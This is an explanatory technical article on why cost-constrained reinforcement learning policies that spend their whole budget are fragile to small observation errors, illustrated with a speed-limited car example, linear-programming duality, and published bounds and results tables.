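# Why cost-constrained reinforcement learning policies near their budget are fragile to observation errors

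## What is a cost budget, and what does it mean for an agent to misperceive its state?

Constrained reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains an agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, to collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit, called the cost budget. The harm might be collisions, or time spent above a speed limit. An agent trained this way can stay within its budget when its observations are accurate, yet exceed it many times over when they are slightly wrong. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal account of this problem and supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing it.

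### Reward, cost and the budget

In ordinary reinforcement learning, time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, a list of numbers that describes its situation, such as its position and speed. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

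A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second number at each step, the cost. Each policy then has two totals, the reward return $V_r$ and the cost return $V_c$:

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, the expectation averages over everything that chance decides, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The task is to

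$$\text{maximise } V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

where κ is the budget.

The idea is older than deep learning. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on CMDPs covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, according to its publisher, Routledge. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a bound on expected total cost the most widely adopted formulation in the field in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Other researchers cap the cost at every step or require the limit to hold with a stated probability.

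A budget on expected total cost limits the average over episodes, so any single episode may exceed it. A car that obeys the speed limit in 19 of 20 episodes and speeds for 100 steps in the other has an average cost of 5 per episode and meets a budget of 5. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

Papers also differ on whether to discount costs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-length episodes and adds up the costs without discounting. Tomilin and colleagues define a discounted cost but report the undiscounted sum per episode. With γ at 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues use, discounting reduces the total for a cost of 1 at each of 200 steps from 200 to about 127.

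Liu and colleagues call a policy feasible if it meets the budget, and optimal if no other feasible policy earns more reward. Any policy that earns more than the optimal one must therefore exceed the budget, and they call such policies "tempting". If a problem has no tempting policies, the budget is unnecessary, because ordinary reinforcement learning would find a feasible policy just by maximizing reward.

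### A car with a speed limit

Suppose a car on a straight track earns more reward at each step the faster it goes. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it exceeds a speed limit, and no cost otherwise. An episode lasts 200 steps and the budget is 5, so the car can speed for 5 steps per episode on average, or 2.5 per cent of the time. Driving at top speed for the whole episode would earn the most reward, but it would incur a cost of 200.

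This is a simplified version of a simulated task called Car-Run, which Liu and colleagues used with the same episode length and budget. In the original, the car is rewarded for progress towards a distant target and also incurs a cost if it leaves its lane. The simplified version keeps two details of the cost that turn out to be important. A car travelling at exactly the speed limit incurs no cost, and any speed above the limit incurs the same cost per step.

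If the budget rose from 5 to 6, the car could speed for one more step per episode, and the best reward it could earn would go up a little. That gain per unit of extra budget is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which economists call a shadow price. The University of Toronto's tutorial *6.1.2 Optimization with an equality constraint* gives a simple example, maximising $x^2$ when $x$ must equal $c$. The best value is $c^2$, which grows at rate $2c$ as $c$ increases, and the multiplier is also $2c$. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on software agents that search knowledge graphs under limits on steps and text, gives the corresponding rule for CMDPs: under standard regularity conditions, λ at the optimum is the derivative of the best reward return with respect to the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) supports this by proving that the best reward is a concave function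 of how far one relaxes the constraints. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a multiplier of zero means a slightly larger budget would bring no first-order gain. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), λ is close to a literal price, since a simulated producer earns profit and its cost is the carbon dioxide it emits. The exact shadow price there is 1.20 units of profit per unit of emissions, and an algorithm that adjusted λ during training settled at about 1.40.

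A designer can state and check a budget, such as five steps of speeding. The alternative is to choose a weight by hand and subtract the weighted cost from the reward. Liu and colleagues grant that this may work in simple problems, but they object that choosing the weight takes good knowledge of the task and that the resulting single score is hard to interpret.

### Acting on the wrong state

Everything so far assumes that the policy receives the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out what changes when it does not. They illustrate the problem with a car that plans its route by GPS and hits a wall because its GPS position and its true position differ. Their model places a function ν between the environment and the policy. With costs added, as in Liu and colleagues, each step runs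 as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. The policy receives $\nu(s)$ instead of $s$, and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$.
3. The environment moves to the next state according to that action and the true state $s$.
4. The reward and the cost follow from what truly happened.

We want to know how far the cost return of the combined system $\pi \circ \nu$, written $V_c(\pi \circ \nu)$, can rise above $V_c(\pi)$. The observation error affects the state and the cost only by changing the agent's action. For example, if a speedometer reads low, the error makes the car go faster only if the policy responds by accelerating.

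Evaluating the policy as if the car were in the perceived state would be a mistake, as Liu and colleagues note in their analysis. A car slightly below the speed limit can accelerate a little and stay legal, but a car at the limit with the same speed reading takes the same action and ends up above it.

The errors need a bound, because a policy that could receive any observation at all would have nothing to go on. The standard bound is a ball of radius ε around the true state:

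$$\|\nu(s) - s\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The subscript $p$ indicates how distance is measured when the state has several components. Liu and colleagues use the maximum norm in their experiments, so every number in the observation may be off by up to ε at the same time. They set ε to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for a drone and a four-legged "ant" robot.

This model does not change the physics. Researchers use a different model, the robust Markov decision process, for problems such as worn brakes, which change how the car responds to an action. The usual model of noisy sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, is also different because it gives each possible observation a fixed probability in each state. Zhang and colleagues argue that such probabilities cannot represent a worst case, where the error is whichever one most harms the policy at hand.

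### Random, constant and worst-case errors

Two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how they behave over time.

A random error is drawn independently at each step. Liu and colleagues test a version in which every observation within ε of the truth is equally likely. The car's speedometer then reads high about as often as it reads low, so some of the errors cancel out.

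A constant error, or bias, is the same at every step, as when a speedometer always reads 0.05 too low, so it doesn't cancel out over time. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies errors between these two, which can change by only a limited amount from one step to the next. If that limit were zero, the error would be a constant bias.

The worst-case error is the function ν, among all those within ε, that makes $V_c(\pi \circ \nu)$ as large as possible. Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic one always exists and that no randomised error can push the cost higher. The worst-case error depends on the policy, so it can differ between two policies trained on the same task. Finding it exactly is rarely practical, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by following the gradient of a learned estimate of future cost, with up to 200 small adjustments to each observation. A measured "worst-case"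 cost is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case cost.

For the simple car, a constant error can also be the worst-case error. If the policy observes only speed and accelerates harder when the reading is lower, the error that raises cost the most is a reading that is too low by the full ε at every step. When the policy observes many quantities, a constant error may no longer be the worst case, because the most harmful direction of error can change from one state to the next.

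Among the causes of real observation errors, Zhang and colleagues mention sensor errors and inaccurate equipment, and Liu and colleagues add mistakes in upstream perception, the software that turns raw camera or radar data into the state the policy receives. A badly calibrated sensor gives something close to a constant error, while electrical noise is closer to a random one. Delay also causes errors. If a car gains 0.02 units of speed per step and its speedometer lags by two steps, the reading is 0.04 too low while the car accelerates, and too high by a similar amount while it brakes. Delay fits the formal model only loosely, because Zhang and colleagues assume the error depends only on the current state, while a lagging sensor's error also depends on the recent past, but the bound on the error's size still applies. Without a deliberate attack, the worst case is better read as a limit on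 the damage than as a forecast.

### Two different margins

Someone who says that a policy has "a safety margin" could mean either of two things.

Budget slack is the unspent part of the budget, $\kappa - V_c(\pi)$, where $V_c(\pi)$ is the nominal cost, the cost with correct observations. Its unit is cost, and it describes an average over whole episodes. Clearance is the distance in state space between where the agent operates and where cost begins. For the car it is how far the speed is below the limit, so its unit is speed and it can change from step to step. The car can have either margin without the other:

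| How the car drives | Nominal cost | Budget slack | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit for all 200 steps | 0 | 5 | None |
| 10% below the limit for all 200 steps | 0 | 5 | 10% of the limit |
| 10% below for 195 steps, above for 5 | 5 | 0 | 10% of the limit for 195 steps |
| At the limit for 195 steps, above for 5 | 5 | 0 | None |

The car in the top row has incurred no cost and still has its whole budget, but any increase in speed would incur cost. The car that stays 10 per cent below the limit except for 5 fast steps has used its whole budget, but for most of the episode it is far from another violation. If the fast steps are equally fast for both cars that take them, the car in the bottom row earns the most reward of the four, but it has neither unused budget nor room below the speed limit.

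A reader can calculate slack from results tables like those in Liu and colleagues by subtracting the listed cost from the budget, but needs the speeds to calculate clearance. An error in perceived speed uses up clearance before slack. Suppose the speedometer reads low by 5 per cent of the limit, and the policy keeps the reading at the speed it used to drive. A car that was driving 10 per cent below the limit is now 5 per cent below it and still incurs no cost. A car that was driving at the limit is now 5 per cent above it, so it starts incurring cost immediately and uses up its five units of slack in five steps.

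## Why does the best policy usually spend its whole budget?

Of the four cars in the table above, the one that earned the most reward spent its whole budget. Liu and colleagues prove with two short lemmas that the best policy in a CMDP does the same, under conditions that most safety problems meet.

The first lemma is that every tempting policy exceeds the budget. A policy that acts on wrong observations still maps true states to actions, so the lemma also applies to it, provided that this mapping belongs to the set of policies under consideration. If a faulty speedometer makes a car following the optimal policy earn more reward than before, the car must be over its budget. Liu and colleagues therefore construct harmful errors by searching for ones that raise reward. Exceeding the budget doesn't imply higher reward, however, because an error can also raise cost while lowering reward.

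### Mixing two policies

According to the second lemma, if a tempting policy exists, the optimal policy has a cost of exactly κ. The proof assumes that the optimal policy has a cost below κ, then uses it to build a better policy. As a made-up example, suppose the budget is 5. Policy A, which we assume is optimal, has a cost of 2 and a reward of 100. Policy B is tempting, with a cost of 12 and a reward of 150.

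1. Choose a weight α at which a blend of the two policies costs exactly the budget:

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c(A)}{V_c(B) - V_c(A)} = \frac{5 - 2}{12 - 2} = 0.3.$$

2. At the start of each episode, toss a biased coin. With probability 0.3 follow B until the episode ends, and otherwise follow A.
3. The expected cost of this mixture is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5, so the mixture is feasible.
4. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 100 = 115, which is more than A's 100. A was therefore not optimal, contrary to the assumption.

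The argument holds for any numbers. If A has slack and B exceeds the budget, κ lies strictly between their costs, so α is strictly between 0 and 1. Any positive share of B then raises the reward, even if B earns only slightly more than A. A policy with slack is therefore never optimal while a tempting policy exists.

If an optimal policy has no slack, any error that raises its expected cost puts it over budget, which is why Liu and colleagues call such policies vulnerable. However, the lemma describes an exact optimum, and trained policies often have nominal costs below the budget. The lemma also covers only budget slack, not how much clearance the policy has.

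### The same result from linear programming

The result also follows from the theory of linear programs, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a problem of this kind if we describe a policy by how often it does things. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Both returns are then weighted sums of these numbers:

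$$V_r = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad V_c = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The visits must be consistent with each other, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there from another state. These conditions and the budget constraint $V_c \le \kappa$ are also linear.

For a linear program with an optimal solution, there is always a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $V_r - \lambda V_c$ over all policies, including those that exceed the budget, and

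$$\lambda\,\big(\kappa - V_c(\pi^*)\big) = 0.$$

This equation is called complementary slackness. At least one of its two factors must be zero, so λ can be positive only if the constraint binds. If the optimal policy leaves some budget unspent, λ is zero and the policy maximises $V_r$ alone, so no policy earns more reward and none is tempting. Therefore, if a tempting policy exists, λ must be positive and the optimal policy's cost must equal κ.

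A and B also show what λ does. B earns 50 more reward than A for 10 more cost, or 5 per unit. Suppose these are the only two policies, and each one's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. At λ = 4, B is better, with a score of 150 − 48 = 102 against A's 100 − 8 = 92. At λ = 6, A is better by 88 to 78. They tie only at λ = 5, with 90 each, and a mixture of them is then also optimal. Raising the budget from 5 to 6 raises the weight on B from 0.3 to 0.4 and the reward from 115 to 120, a gain of 5, which equals λ.

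*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives a different argument for why the multiplier is zero when a policy is under budget. It fixes a policy and looks for the λ that penalises it most, where the penalty is λ times the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the budget. If the policy is under budget, that λ is zero, because any positive λ would turn the penalty into a bonus. If the policy is over budget, a larger λ always penalises it more, without limit. A positive, finite λ can therefore be a solution only if the cost equals the budget.

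The converse of complementary slackness does not hold. If the most rewarding policy of all costs exactly κ, it spends the whole budget, but λ can still be zero because a larger budget would bring no more reward. When there are infinitely many states, the usual proofs that λ exists also require a policy that stays strictly below the budget. Vignola and colleagues make the stronger assumption that some policy stays below the budget by a fixed amount under every model of the environment they initially consider possible. They need this policy so that learning can begin safely, and it need not be good in any other way.

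### When the best policy keeps some budget

The lemma requires a tempting policy, a way to mix policies, and a budget on expected cost. If any one of these is missing, the best policy may not use its whole budget.

If no policy is tempting, the budget does not lower the best achievable reward. The simple car can speed for at most 200 steps, so with a budget of 250 it would drive at top speed throughout and still have 50 units left. Liu and colleagues test for such cases by checking whether the budget exceeds the largest possible cost of a single step. When the budget applies to total cost, it has to be compared with the largest possible total instead. The car's cost is at most 1 per step and its actual budget is 5, so it passes the single-step test even though it has many tempting policies.

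A real experiment can come close to having no tempting policy. In Point Goal, a task in which a simulated robot drives to a goal near a hazardous area, Sootla and colleagues set the budget at 20, roughly the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint. In their training data, the unconstrained agent's mean cost was 16.18, which is below the budget. Its task score was 2.89, while agents trained with a constraint on average cost scored between 2.90 and 2.96. These differences are negligible given standard deviations of about 0.5. We have no reason to expect agents to use up a budget like this one, because it rules out little that would raise their scores.

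Mixing matters because a set of policies may have gaps. If A and B were the only policies and a coin toss were not allowed, A would be the best feasible policy and would keep its slack of 3. Liu and colleagues close such gaps by giving the policy an extra variable that holds the result of the coin toss for the whole episode, and they prove the lemma for this enlarged set of policies. In the finite, discounted case the extra variable is unnecessary. The average of two consistent sets of visit counts is also consistent, so some ordinary policy that randomises its actions has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture.

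Neural network policies are a harder case, because a network of a given size cannot represent every rule. Liu and colleagues argue that the enlarged set is not always needed in practice, because in most environments the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set. So if one policy costs less than the budget κ and another costs more, some policy costs exactly κ. This is weaker than what the lemma requires, because that policy might earn less reward than one that costs less than κ. In tasks like the car's, the best policy probably still spends the whole budget, since a policy with budget left can speed for slightly longer and gain slightly more reward, but connectedness alone does not prove this.

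Agents can also mix behaviours without a coin flip. Sootla and colleagues found that, in a double-pendulum task, agents trained with two standard methods learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and avoid cost from others. The environment was deterministic, and the randomly chosen starting position determined which behaviour the agent followed. The agents met the budget on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes.

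### Meeting the budget on average

A mixture of A and B meets a budget of 5 on average, but in 30 per cent of episodes it follows a policy whose average cost is 12. The car that speeds for 100 steps in one episode out of 20 also has a low average cost but rare, large violations.

Frequent small violations are also possible. A car that speeds for 6 steps in five out of six episodes, and never in the sixth, has an average cost of exactly 5 but exceeds the budget in 83 per cent of its episodes. Because costs are never negative, at most half of all episodes can cost twice the budget or more, and at most a tenth can cost ten times the budget or more.

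Sootla and colleagues measured how costs were distributed in several tasks. The table gives the mean cost and two quantiles for Point Goal and Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region. A 90% quantile of 52 means that at least a tenth of episodes had a cost of 52 or more. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds the budget as an explicit constraint on each policy update. The two Lagrangian methods differ in how they adjust λ, and the PID version uses a feedback rule from control engineering.

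| Training method | Reacher, budget 10: mean | 90% | 99% | Point Goal, budget 20: mean | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| Lagrangian | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| Sauté | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

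On Reacher, CPO's mean cost is within half a per cent of the budget, as the second lemma would lead us to expect of an optimal policy. At least a tenth of its episodes cost 11.69 or more. The Lagrangian agents had lower mean costs, but their training had not converged on this task, so we can infer little from those means about where their costs would have settled. On Point Goal, every method met the budget on average, but all except Sauté had a 90% cost quantile of 52, or 2.6 times the budget. These figures all come from data collected during training, and tests of finished policies might give somewhat different ones.

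Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté, applies the limit to every episode. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can respond to it, and replaces the normal reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. The second lemma doesn't cover this per-episode limit. The average cost can equal the limit only if every episode costs exactly that much, so it must be lower when chance makes episode costs differ. On Reacher the average was 4.51, although the highest-cost episodes came close to 10.

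Agents still have an incentive to spend under this stricter rule. On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40, Sauté agents had mean costs between 37.6 and 38.4 across six settings of the penalty, and the 95% quantiles of their costs were all between 39.4 and 39.7. They stayed within the budget in nearly all episodes and typically used about 95% of it.

Many episodes can also exceed the budget even when the average cost is well below it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task from their own history, without updating the network. Each test run had a budget drawn at random from a range. The table gives their results for Safe AD, an existing method that they retrained on new data. The last column is calculated from their figures for how often episodes exceeded the budget and by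 how much.

| Task | Range of budgets | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess when over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid with hidden obstacles) | 1–15 | 3.85 | 22.9% | 2.6 |
| PointGoal (hidden hazards) | 10–50 | 10.04 | 13.9% | 30 |
| CarGoal (hidden hazards) | 10–50 | 14.77 | 20.7% | 28 |
| HalfCheetah (hidden speed limit) | 0–15 | 3.70 | 12.3% | 20 |
| Ant (hidden speed limit) | 0–15 | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6 |

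In PointGoal, the average budget was 30 and the mean cost was a third of that, yet about one episode in seven went over budget, by an average of 30 units. Some of these violations were due to low budgets rather than variation between episodes. An agent with an expected cost of 10 will often exceed a budget of 10 but rarely one of 50. The pooled figures do not separate the two effects.

A lower mean cost does not guarantee fewer violations. In HalfCheetah, a method that Kwon and colleagues developed had a slightly lower mean cost than Safe AD (3.59 compared with 3.70), but it exceeded its budget in 15.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 12.3 per cent for Safe AD. It went over by less, about 13 units each time compared with 20. They therefore recommend reporting both the frequency and the size of violations alongside the mean.

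### Optimal solutions that fail after tiny errors

Optimisation researchers met a similar problem well before deep reinforcement learning. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a collection of test problems. They changed each problem's coefficients slightly and checked whether the original optimal solution still satisfied the constraints.

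Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) summarise the results in *Robust optimization*. They applied random errors of 0.01 per cent to all coefficients except those that looked exact, such as simple fractions. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of that constraint's limit (its right-hand side).

One example is PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405, and the weights include numbers such as −8.598819. Weights like these probably describe real machines or processes, which nobody can measure to seven digits. In the worst case, small errors in the weights (0.01 per cent according to the 2002 paper, 0.1 per cent according to the 2000 paper) made the solution miss the requirement by 450 per cent.

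The 2000 paper also reports that the solution violated the constraint in half of 1,000 random sets of errors, and that in 18 per cent of the sets it missed the requirement by more than 150 per cent. One would expect a binding constraint to be violated about half the time, because when the solution has no slack, a random error is as likely to cause a violation as to create slack.

The violations were so large because the solution relied on huge positive and negative terms that almost cancelled, not because it had no slack. A slight error in any of these terms was large compared with their sum. An error of 0.1 per cent in each weight can change the sum by at most 0.1 per cent of its terms' combined size, ignoring their signs. For the sum to miss 23.4 by 450 per cent, or about 105 units, the terms must have a combined size of around 100,000.

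These errors were in the problem's data, whereas an observation error leaves the problem unchanged and alters what the agent does. Another example in the 2002 paper is closer to an observation error. In it, an antenna has 40 rings, each with its own weight, and its signal must stay between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept the problem's data exact but assumed that engineers could set the weights only to within 0.1 per cent. In 100 random trials, the signal missed its permitted range by as much as 1,338.

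A binding constraint makes some violation likely, but the size of the violation depends on how strongly the error affects the constraint. Optimal solutions of linear programs normally have binding constraints, yet in 77 of the 90 NETLIB problems no constraint was off by more than half. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also found solutions that withstood the errors and were almost as good as the originals.

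## How does a small error in the perceived state become a violation?

As in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear programs, the harm from a small observation error depends only partly on whether the constraint binds. It also depends on how the policy responds to the error and how close the agent already is to the hazard.

### From a wrong reading to a cost

Suppose the car's policy is a simple speed controller, which accelerates when the speedometer reads below a target speed and brakes when it reads above. Let $e$ be the error, meaning the reading minus the true speed. An error then leads to a cost as follows:

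1. The car is travelling at the speed limit, which is also its target, when the speedometer starts to read 0.05 too low, so $e = -0.05$.
2. The policy receives a speed below the target and accelerates.
3. The reading reaches the target when the true speed is 0.05 above the limit.
4. The step incurs a cost of 1, because cost depends on the true speed.

The controller settles where the reading equals the target, so the true speed is the target minus the error.

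The error adds no cost if any step in this chain is missing. For example, a heavy car might gain very little speed before the reading became accurate again.

### Why errors at a boundary do not cancel

The car stays close to the hazard for the rest of the episode because of how its reward and cost vary with speed. Using the whole budget would not by itself keep it there. Reward rises with speed up to the limit, while cost stays at zero until the car passes it, so driving below the limit gives up reward without reducing cost. With accurate observations, the best plan is therefore to drive exactly at the limit, apart from the few steps of speeding that the budget allows.

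*(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, 2021) describes the same pattern in control engineering, with a controller that repeatedly plans several steps ahead using a model of the system. One state variable must not exceed 2.8. Without noise, the controller lets the variable rise to exactly 2.8 and then moves along the limit.

At such a boundary, cost responds to errors on one side only. Let $c(v)$ be the cost of a step at speed $v$, and let an error change the true speed by δ in either direction. Then

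$$c(v_{\text{lim}} - \delta) = 0, \qquad c(v_{\text{lim}}) = 0, \qquad c(v_{\text{lim}} + \delta) = 1.$$

If the two errors are equally likely, the average speed is still at the limit, but the average cost is 1/2. The error towards the hazard adds a unit of cost, and the error away from it cannot reduce the cost, which was already zero. An error of 0.0001 does as much harm as one of 0.05, because every speed above the limit has the same cost.

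This kind of cost is common. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), for example, uses a cost of 1 for each step that violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Other costs grow with the size of the violation. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated humanoids to walk and penalise any shortfall below a minimum speed:

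$$c = [v_{\min} - v]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Errors don't cancel under this cost either, but small errors do less harm. If a walker's speed varies around $v_{\min}$ with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the average cost is about 0.4σ per step, which shrinks with the error.

Errors would cancel only if the cost could be negative. For one of their comparison methods, Milosevic and colleagues used $c = v_{\text{target}} - v$, with a target speed of 1.2 metres per second, and required the discounted total to be at most zero. A step at 1.1 metres per second then has a cost of 0.1, and a step at 1.3 has a cost of −0.1, which cancels it. However, a walker could also offset very slow steps with very fast ones. Offsetting would make no sense for most safety costs, such as collisions.

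An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows the asymmetry in trained agents. They chose errors to minimize the agent's reward, which in the running tasks means slowing the agent down. Across four tasks, these errors reduced the reward of ordinarily trained agents by 12 to 57 per cent but lowered cost by at most about 1.5 units per episode, because every agent's cost was already below 3 without the errors. Errors of the same size in the harmful direction raised the car's cost by more than 180.

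### The car with a faulty speedometer

Suppose the car plans to speed for 5 steps and hold the limit for the other 195, for a nominal cost of 5. Its speedometer now has independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the car reaches its new speed within one step, and that the 5 fast steps are too fast for any error to bring them below the limit. About half of the other 195 steps then violate the limit, and the expected cost is

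$$5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 195 = 102.5,$$

or about 20 times the budget. The standard deviation between episodes is only about 7, so nearly every episode costs between 80 and 125.

If the speedometer instead reads too low by a constant amount, the car exceeds the limit on all 200 steps. If it reads too high by a constant amount, the car drives below the limit for 195 steps, still incurs a cost of 5 from its fast steps, and loses some reward. In a fleet where half the speedometers read low and half read high, the average cost is 102.5, the same as with random errors, but half the cars speed all the time.

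Real cars change speed gradually, which partly averages out independent errors. If the controller closes only a tenth of the perceived gap to its target speed at each step, errors with standard deviation σ make the true speed vary by only about 0.23σ. This makes violations rarer for a car whose target is below the limit, but a car whose target is the limit itself still exceeds it about half the time. Gradual changes don't average out a constant error, which eventually shifts the true speed by its full amount.

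Now let the target be a distance $m$ below the limit, so that $m$ is the car's clearance. The car violates the limit only when the speedometer reads low by more than $m$. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the car again responds within one step, the violation rate is

$$P(-e > m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) derives an equivalent formula and notes that it is exact for normal noise. Brüdigam points out that a system exactly on its constraint has a violation probability of exactly 50 per cent. Both works deal with noise in the system's motion, but the formula carries over because the car's controller turns an error in the reading into an equal and opposite error in the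 true speed.

The table applies the formula to a car that aims for a constant speed for 200 steps and never speeds deliberately. The last column adds a constant error, so the speedometer reads low by σ on average.

| Clearance | Violation rate, no bias | Expected cost, no bias | Expected cost, reading low by σ on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 168 |
| σ | 15.9% | 32 | 100 |
| 1.96σ | 2.5% | 5 | 34 |
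| 2.96σ | 0.15% | 0.3 | 5 |

A clearance of 1.96σ keeps violations to 5 steps in 200. Accidental speeding then uses the whole budget, so none is left for deliberate speeding. A constant error requires extra clearance equal to the error, which matches Brüdigam's correction for noise with a non-zero mean.

These figures depend on the shape of the error distribution. If a designer knows only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, guaranteeing the same 2.5 per cent requires 6.2σ of clearance under Cantelli's inequality, a general bound that Brüdigam uses. If no error is larger than ε, a clearance of ε prevents every violation. When all errors up to ε are equally likely, a clearance of 0.95ε keeps violations to 2.5 per cent. For a car that responds immediately, guarding against this kind of random error therefore takes almost as much clearance as guarding against the worst case.

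An agent has a reason to leave room for errors only if they are present during training. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the action range, to every action in both training and evaluation. Violations caused by the noise then count towards the nominal cost, so training can respond to them.

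### Bounds for any constrained problem

We could calculate the car's cost because we knew exactly how its policy and speed respond to an error. Liu and colleagues derive two upper bounds that apply much more widely. The bounds depend on the error size ε, the discount factor γ, the largest possible single-step cost $C_m$, and two new quantities.

The first is the smoothness of the policy, $L$. It relies on the total variation distance, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ:

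$$D_{\text{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s'),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s') - \pi(a \mid s)\big|.$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policy never takes the same action in both states. Liu and colleagues assume that this distance is at most $L$ times the distance between the two states, so a smoother policy has a smaller $L$. An error of size ε then changes the action probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$. If $L\varepsilon$ is 0.01, we can match up the random choices of the misled and correctly informed policies so that they act differently at most 1 per cent of the time. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a more direct measure, the largest total variation distance that any error within ε produces in a given state. This is no larger than $L\varepsilon$ whenever $L$ exists.

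The second quantity, $p_s$, is the highest chance, across the available actions, of moving from state $s$ to an unsafe state in one step. An unsafe state is one that incurs cost.

The one-step bound covers an agent that misperceives state $s$ once and observes correctly from then on. Its expected cost from that state rises by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

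The proof is short:

1. With and without the error, the agent starts in the same true state and follows the same policy after the first step. The two expected costs can differ only because the first action has different probabilities.
2. The difference is therefore a sum over actions. Each term is the change in that action's probability times the expected cost of taking it, now and later.
3. The absolute changes in probability add up to twice the total variation distance, which is at most $2L\varepsilon$.
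4. The immediate cost of any action is at most $p_s C_m$, since only unsafe states incur cost. The later cost is at most $\gamma C_m/(1-\gamma)$, the total if every later step had the maximum cost.

The episodic bound covers errors at every step. For a policy that meets its budget κ when its observations are correct,

$$V_c(\pi \circ \nu) \le \kappa + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

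To prove it, Liu and colleagues treat the misled policy as a second policy and apply the original CPO paper's bound on the difference between two policies' costs. One part of that bound adds up the effects of single wrong actions, each of which the one-step bound limits. The other part accounts for wrong actions leading the agent to states it would not otherwise visit. Finally, they replace the policy's nominal cost with κ, which is at least as large. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the same tools to bound the loss of reward.

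The smoothness assumption excludes the speed controller. If a deterministic policy responds to a slightly different reading with a slightly different acceleration, the total variation distance is 1, however small the difference. No finite $L$ can satisfy the assumption for arbitrarily small errors, which is why a tiny error can add about 100 to the car's cost even though the bounds shrink to zero with ε. Liu and colleagues' agents draw each action from a normal distribution around a mean, so nearby readings give overlapping distributions. The less random their actions are, the larger $L$ becomes.

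*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) includes a bound on discounted cost that does not require the policy to be smooth. However, the bound applies to a different setting, where the controller tracks how likely each state is and the error is in the probabilities it assumes about its sensors and the system.

### Testing the episodic bound

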